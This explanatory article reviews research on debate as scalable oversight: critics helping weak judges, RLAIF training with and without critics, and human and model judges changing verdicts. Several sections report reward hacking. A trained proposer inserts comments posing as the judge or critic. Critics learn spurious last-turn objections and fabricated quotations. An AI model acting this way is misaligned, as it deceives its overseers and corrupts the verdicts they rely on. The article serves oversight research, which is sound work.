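Elasky and colleagues conclude from such transcripts and from the scores that a critic helps only if it classifies answers more accurately than the judge does alone, and if the judge tests what the critic says instead of summarizing it. The next table shows both conditions. Its macro-F1 figures are calculated from the gains and shares of verdicts that Elasky and colleagues published. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own.

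| Debater / judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 from the answer alone | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% → 53% |

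The critic was clearly better than the judge in the three pairs that gained, and no better or worse in the other two. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough for a pair to gain.

With only five pairs, the effects of the two conditions can't be separated, because the pairs that failed one also failed the other. gpt-oss-20B may have stopped checking because it was a careless judge, or a critic less accurate than itself may have been little help. The figures for checking come from a single reviewer, Claude Opus, which read samples of the transcripts, and no person verified its labels. The drop from 82% to 31% is too large for labeling errors to matter much, but smaller differences may not be real.

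The gain also shrinks as the judge improves. When Elasky and colleagues let Qwen3.5-122B judge debates between copies of itself, the critic's advantage over consultancy on code fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score with a critic hardly changed (0.84), while the score without one rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points. The longer prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests, which led it to invent bugs in correct programs. In one case it rejected a program that both debaters had correctly approved.

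A critic helps most when the judge can't evaluate the answer alone but can follow an objection. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) recommends testing for this before relying on a critic, by comparing the critic's score with the judge's on a small set of answers with known verdicts and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed results when weaker models acted as judges.

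### What critics miss and what they invent

The critic's most common mistake was agreeing with a wrong answer, which happened with 7% to 20% of all answers, depending on the pair. In at least 85% of the cases reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's approach to the problem and checked the answer only within that approach. Since the critic was a copy of the proposer, it probably shared many of its blind spots.

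Critics objected to correct answers less often, in about 1% to 2% of puzzles and 3% to 11% of programs. The difference probably comes from how easily the judge can check the objection. The judge can compare a false claim about a grid puzzle with the example grids, but it can't run a program, so a false account of what the program does sounds plausible. One critic traced a correct program but skipped a step that updates a counter, and reported that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its trace.

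This critic was free to agree with the proposer, and both could win if the answer was right. The results therefore show what an independent reviewer adds. A critic whose reward depends on the judge rejecting the answer, by contrast, has a reason to object to everything.

### Training a model with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts are the rewards for training another. Arnesen and colleagues had earlier trained debaters to argue for assigned answers about a text the judge couldn't see, and this training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. Kenton and colleagues instead measured whether the model that answers the questions gets better at answering them.

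A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes were in favour, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model learned both roles, and each player could reason privately at any length before writing its message. Training used the true answers only in a separate run, in which a program replaced the judge and compared each answer with the correct one.

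| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the true answer | 77.3% |

Compared with training without a critic, training with one scored 2.1 points higher and training on true answers scored 4.7 points higher, so the critic closed 45% of the gap.

This percentage is less certain than the 2.1 points because only one run used true answers. If that run's peak had been a point higher or lower, the percentage would have been 37% or 57%, respectively. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

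The results after the peak matter more, because someone who trains a model on a task without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to drop, and so can't stop at the right moment. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the proposer's accuracy and the judge's MCC fell, so the proposer was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

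The transcripts show that the proposer fooled the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all of them did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer trained with a critic didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

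Slower training could explain part of the difference. In the runs with a critic, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. They report no run without a critic at the lower rate, so some of the reward hacking may have been delayed rather than prevented. However, neither player was clearly improving after about 40% of training, and accuracy still held.

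Two other attempts to help the judge failed. Showing it two solutions to compare sped up reward hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps, so the judge could check each one, gave a lower peak and then a steeper decline. Dividing a solution into steps doesn't help the judge much if no one points out the wrong step.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a length limit, the critic's messages grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe the longer text. Accuracy then collapsed, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the paper.

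A simple calculation suggests why. What the proposer can gain by solving a problem correctly is the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. These rates are invented:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge, no critic | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Harsh critic | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Critic that always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

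A harsh critic can persuade the judge to reject most correct answers without reducing the proposer's incentive to answer correctly. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject every answer, the proposer no longer has that incentive.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted points for longer ones. All three limits kept the game balanced, and peak accuracy was similar. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated.

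The 150-word limit keeps the critic from fully explaining some errors. The missing fence post takes only a sentence to explain, but a subtle mistake in the middle of a long proof may take a page. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see the need for a limit as a weakness of the current protocol, and suggest that other protocols or instructions to the judge might replace the limit.

The critic has an advantage even when its messages are short, because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this advantage, and even that the critic may lie, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a critic that helps a judge evaluate answers after training, when a false objection can lead the judge to reject a right answer.

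One prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to find the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both critics behaved the same way. They pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with the true answers to find out what it could do. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded directly for doing so. When it had to convince the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or the judge rarely changed its verdict. This resembles the failure of gpt-oss-20B, in that a critic can identify the correct answer and still not get the judge to use it.

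All of this concerns problems with a single final answer, where the judge had to rule on the answer rather than the reasoning. A critic may correctly point out a faulty step in a solution that still reaches the right answer. The judge then has to solve the problem itself to rule correctly, which is the work the critic was supposed to spare it. Elasky and colleagues left such problems out of their main tests because their models often reached right answers through faulty reasoning.

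### Critics that won with spurious objections

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve problems from MATH, an easier set, and to criticize solutions. The proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training instead of better.

In the debates with four turns, the critic spoke second and last. It learned to call the solution correct in its first message and then emphatically condemn it in its final one, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected more and more correct answers. A stronger judge resisted for longer, but it also came to reject more correct answers.

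The proposer could improve because a right answer can still earn more than a wrong one when the judge rejects most of both, as with the harsh critic in the table of invented rates. A model trained this way may be a good solver even though the judge's verdicts have become nearly useless as labels. Someone who keeps only the proposer can tolerate this only up to a point, as the collapse in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit shows.

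Several differences could explain why one critic behaved better than the other. Kenton and colleagues stress that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems. When nearly every solution is right, a critic that earns points only from rejections has few real errors to find and can win mainly by inventing them. Kenton and colleagues also used short critiques, harder problems and a more capable judge. The Qwen results come from a single illustrative set of runs, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

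### Selecting the most convincing critique

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by selecting among many generated responses, because training runs are expensive. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, gave each exchange a one-word verdict, and the probability of a "yes" was the proposer's score.

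Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *N*, the chance of keeping it is (*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*. With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top-ranked one has an 18% chance, compared with 2% for a random draw. Critiques are selected the same way, except that the critic's goal is the lowest score. Researchers can therefore raise *n* as a substitute for more training, and they can do so for one player without changing the other.

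Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary, unselected critic removed this effect on programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean. On grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, however, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by 20 points.

Selecting the best of 10 critiques added almost nothing on average, but it helped on five of the ten programming problems, where only the more convincing critiques contained a counterexample. In one of these, the program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit a whole tree. A weak critique tested the formula on a tree with a centre and two neighbours and wrongly marked the result, 6, as correct. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

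The true value is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour, and reaching the other from there takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique gave a case in which the formula does fail, but its value for that case was wrong, and the judge accepted it anyway. Selection by a judge favours definite counterexamples, and this one was close enough to the truth to lead to the right verdict.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that fixed critics worked no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn along with the proposer. The most likely explanation is that the two studies put different amounts of optimization pressure on the proposer. Choosing the best of 10 solutions can't produce tricks that the model would never write by itself, such as posing as the judge in every solution, but long training can. During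 long training, a proposer may also learn to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that optimizing the critic might be necessary only under stronger pressure, and that its test was too noisy to detect small effects.

A follow-up comment on the post suggests an easier improvement, which is to average the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques. This helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique helped little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A single critique may be poor by chance, and one misleading critique has less effect on an average.

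### When another round helps

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals. In the three pairs that gained from a critic, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read only the critic's opening message or the whole debate, with no significant difference in macro-F1. For Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, the extra speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but did not make the verdicts more accurate overall.

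Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. During training, this judge's MCC held up best when the proposer could answer the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst without a critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it came close to the level reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. For the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs.

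| | Pressure to convince the judge | Effect of a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | None beyond the prompt | None |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection of the best of 10 solutions | Better programs and puzzle answers, worse formal proofs |
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | Training | None |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Training | More reliable judge and more accurate proposer |

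The experiments measure different things. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a rebuttal improves verdicts on answers that already exist. Their critics had not learned to exploit the judge, so the first message usually contained whatever the critic knew and left little for a reply to correct. With the weakened judge, however, training taught the critic to fabricate quotations from the solution and falsely accuse the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A proposer that can reply can expose a made-up quotation. Its replies were also full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematics.

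The result for Qwen3-4B shows that a rebuttal does not always help a weak judge. It helped when the critic had learned in training to make false objections and the judge couldn't recognize them as false on its own. Who speaks last probably matters too. Kenton and colleagues let the proposer speak last, whereas in the concurrent experiment the critic spoke last and used that turn for an attack that nobody could answer. A direct test would train the same models with the same judge and change only the order of the last two messages.

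For a designer who only needs verdicts, the shorter protocol also uses far fewer tokens. On code, the Qwen3.5-122B pair used about 31,000 tokens per problem when the critic spoke once and 60,000 in the full debate. Consultancy, in which the proposer defends itself, used 38,000 and gave the judge far less useful information than a single critique.

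## How human and model judges change their answers after a debate

In an early test of whether debate helps judges, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read, and could support their answers with verified quotations. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks. Debate again helped all but the weakest judge when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 improved with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering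 alone.

Gains in accuracy are harder to interpret when the judge can't read the story. Such a judge learns something from almost any quotation, so accuracy can rise even if the rebuttals add nothing. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, raised human accuracy from 60% to 78%. Debate raised it to 88%, so the opponent accounts for only 10 of the 28 points that people gained, compared with 22 of the 28 that models gained. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%. Judging without the story is also a different problem from supervising a system whose argument the judge can read but not follow.

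The benefit of debate also depends on which passages the debaters quote. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with models, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. The models quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of the text they quoted in debates had already been quoted.

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study also had the stronger model argue for its own answer. When it argued alone (consultancy), judges mostly accepted that answer whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

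### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change to judge factual claims on these subjects. The judges had either two AI advisors arguing opposite sides or a single advisor.

Judgments were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate also improved calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Accuracy rose by up to 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs, on the COVID-19 claims, but by only 4.7 points among skeptics who had initially misjudged claims.

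In a second study, models judged the same kinds of exchange. Models with humanlike personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas.

### How 172 people changed their minds

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions. Their October 2026 experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then given up.

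Each participant picked a statement and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements (consultancy), and answered again. The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, two of which compare debate with consultancy. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published percentages.

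| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

The correction and misleading rates used earlier for agents in a consensus debate also apply to judges. Debate corrected 35% of the people who started out wrong and misled 11% of those who started out right. For consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%. Consultancy changed more minds than debate, but it moved people towards false statements at about the same rate as towards true ones. It also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

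The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so even random guessing would have improved its score. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance for a group of 92. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. If 23 people had switched answers regardless of the truth, at least 19 would have moved to the right answer in only about 1 in 70 such experiments.

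Participants with a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft, improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those with a true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Rahman et al. found the reverse. One explanation is that people give up a belief about supersonic aircraft more easily than one about vaccines or the climate, but those who were wrong also had more room to improve. Neither group's gain was significant by itself.

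In another experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether the correction carried over to a different statement on the same subject by asking about that statement after the debate. Accuracy was 58.4%, with a margin of error from 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether it did.

### Votes among human judges

Several people can judge the same debate and vote. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting their participants, after the experiments, into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They compared a plain majority vote with one that weights each person's answer by the confidence they reported after the debate. If two people choose "banned" with confidences of 40 and 35, and the third chooses "research" with a confidence of 90, "research" wins the weighted vote by 90 to 75.

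| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The weighted vote had the highest accuracy of all the methods Carro and colleagues tried with people, but it was right for only two more groups out of 72 than the plain vote. Voting added little to the improvement from reading the debate, since individual judges in a largely overlapping sample were right 61.3% of the time after the debate.

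Weighting judgments by confidence is reasonable because confident judges were more often right. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 were 75.0% accurate, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. In Khan and colleagues' test, where debaters could quote the story, judgments with at least 75% confidence were 94% accurate and made up 65% of the total.

Discussing the debate did not reliably make participants more accurate. When small groups talked in a chat room for up to ten minutes after reading the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who instead talked with two models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

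### Why model judges gained less

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to models that were less capable than the debaters.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was just short of significance, and consultancy lowered the model's accuracy by about as much, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

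According to the paper's title, humans correct their judgments through debate while weaker AI models do not. Much of that contrast comes from differences in starting accuracy. The models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they began with few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 10.5% of its right answers, the same share as the human judges, and corrected 18% of its wrong ones, compared with 35% for people. But if people had started at 85% accuracy and abandoned and corrected answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy would also have fallen, by almost 4 points. Even after its decline, Claude was right far more often than the human judges.

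Carro and colleagues made model judges start out wrong by writing a false general belief into the judges' instructions. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

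### Panels of model judges

Carro and colleagues used the same method to build panels with a known majority. In panels of three, either two judges received the true belief and one the false belief, or the reverse. Panels of seven split four to three. After reading the debate, the judges discussed it for three rounds and answered again. The uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the mixed panels drew on five models.

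Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority, as one would expect from the research on conformity. But in uniform panels, those who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong:

| Minority judges who switched | From right to wrong | From wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
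| Three judges, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels of three, judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong, even though they reported slightly more confidence. The difference in how often they changed could be due to chance once confidence is taken into account. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when the judges are alike. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models held more firmly to the false belief in their instructions than to the true one.

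The reversal in mixed panels is statistically clear only with seven judges, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels combined different models with invented demographic profiles, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Requiring a panel to agree lowered accuracy the most, from 49.0% to 44.0% in uniform panels of three. The drop was largest in panels where most judges held the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. Voting without discussion was safer, but neither plain nor weighted votes became significantly more accurate after the debate, and panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three.

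### Letting the models settle their disagreement

If a judge is too weak to decide between two experts, the experts could try to settle the question themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a protocol based on human mediation:

1. Two different models answer the question separately. If their answers differ, they begin a discussion.
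2. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree.
3. Each model updates its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

In the fence debate, A and C would set aside the cost estimates and recognize that their disagreement depends on whether there is a post at both ends. Ideally, A would then adopt C's answer of 11.

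Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. In the comparison debates, each model had to defend its first answer throughout. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
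| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| First answer of the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Over both pairs, judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate, which is about chance when choosing between one right and one wrong answer. Double consultancy, in which the models never read each other's arguments, averaged 57.0%, so much of Disagreement Resolution's lead over debate came from debate's poor result. Always taking the stronger model's first answer would have scored 64.6%, higher than all three protocols. A designer can usually identify the stronger model with a small set of questions with known answers.

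The models' moves explain why one pair did better than the other. Jiang and colleagues published how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer while the two disagreed. From these figures, one can calculate each model's chance of switching on a given turn:

| | Switched when wrong | Switched when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
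| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o adopted the other answer almost every time, whether or not its own was right. Claude was only slightly more selective, so discussions between the two ended on an answer almost at random. Kimi K2 gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, so its discussions with GLM-4.6 tended to end on the right answer.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was supposed to verify the agreement, but it adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues call an agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude nearly always agreed, yet the final answer was right less than 40% of the time. Most of those discussions ended with a wrong answer being accepted, even though one of the models had started with the right one.

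A judge that could evaluate the arguments would be a better safeguard, but it would need Disagreement Resolution less. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, while debate did about 3 points better for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both expert models are trying to find the truth, and say that both protocols would be vulnerable to a dishonest model.

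### Cooperating without having to agree

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) keep the cooperation but drop the aim of agreement. In their collaborative debate, two different models decide whether another model's response contains a mistake. They debate only if their first answers differ. Each model then adds evidence that the other missed, accepts the other's correct points, looks for weaknesses in its own claims and states its confidence. A program checks quotations for an exact match. The judge then reads the whole transcript, including any remaining disagreement.

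In the fence example, this would keep C's objection visible to the judge even if A never accepted it. In Disagreement Resolution, the objection would lose most of its influence once C adopted A's answer.

Chen and colleagues compared this procedure with a competitive debate, in which the models defend opposite verdicts, and with one in which they seek consensus. The task was to find errors in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of problem. They scored the results with F2, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are justified, with recall, the share of errors found, and gives more weight to recall:

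F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

The averages below come from ten runs. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

| | Better single model | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
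| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. Chen and colleagues often found debaters in the competitive transcripts misrepresenting the task or making overconfident claims, which led the judge to miss many errors. Part of the gap also arose because the competitive models debated every response, even those they had initially agreed on. Limiting the debates to disagreements improved their scores, but they still trailed collaborative debate for every pair of models.

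The advantage over the better single model was at most 2.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with the weaker Mistral-Small. F2 also penalizes false alarms only lightly when errors are common. If 60 of 100 responses contain a mistake, a system that flags all 100 gets an F2 score of 88. On F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored practically the same in a single run with collaborative debate (76.3) and consensus debate (76.1).

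Chen and colleagues also present a proof that collaborative debate is at least as good as consensus debate, which is at least as good as competitive debate. The ranking depends heavily on their setup. They judge competitive debate by its worst stable outcome, in which the debaters' messages give the judge no information, and the other two by their best stable outcomes. They also assume that collaborating models are rewarded for giving information about the true answer. In the experiment, the models were only prompted to cooperate, and a designer would already need to know the answer to reward true information directly.

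### When both models start with the same mistake

Neither cooperative protocol examines an error that both models make at the start. Jiang and colleagues left questions with such errors out of their test, and Chen and colleagues' procedure skips the debate on them.

Chen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the judge sided with the correct model every time the two models disagreed. This would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the models and the task. Both models make the remaining 23% to 82% of these errors. To find any of them, a protocol would also have to send a sample of the agreed answers to a person or an independent test.
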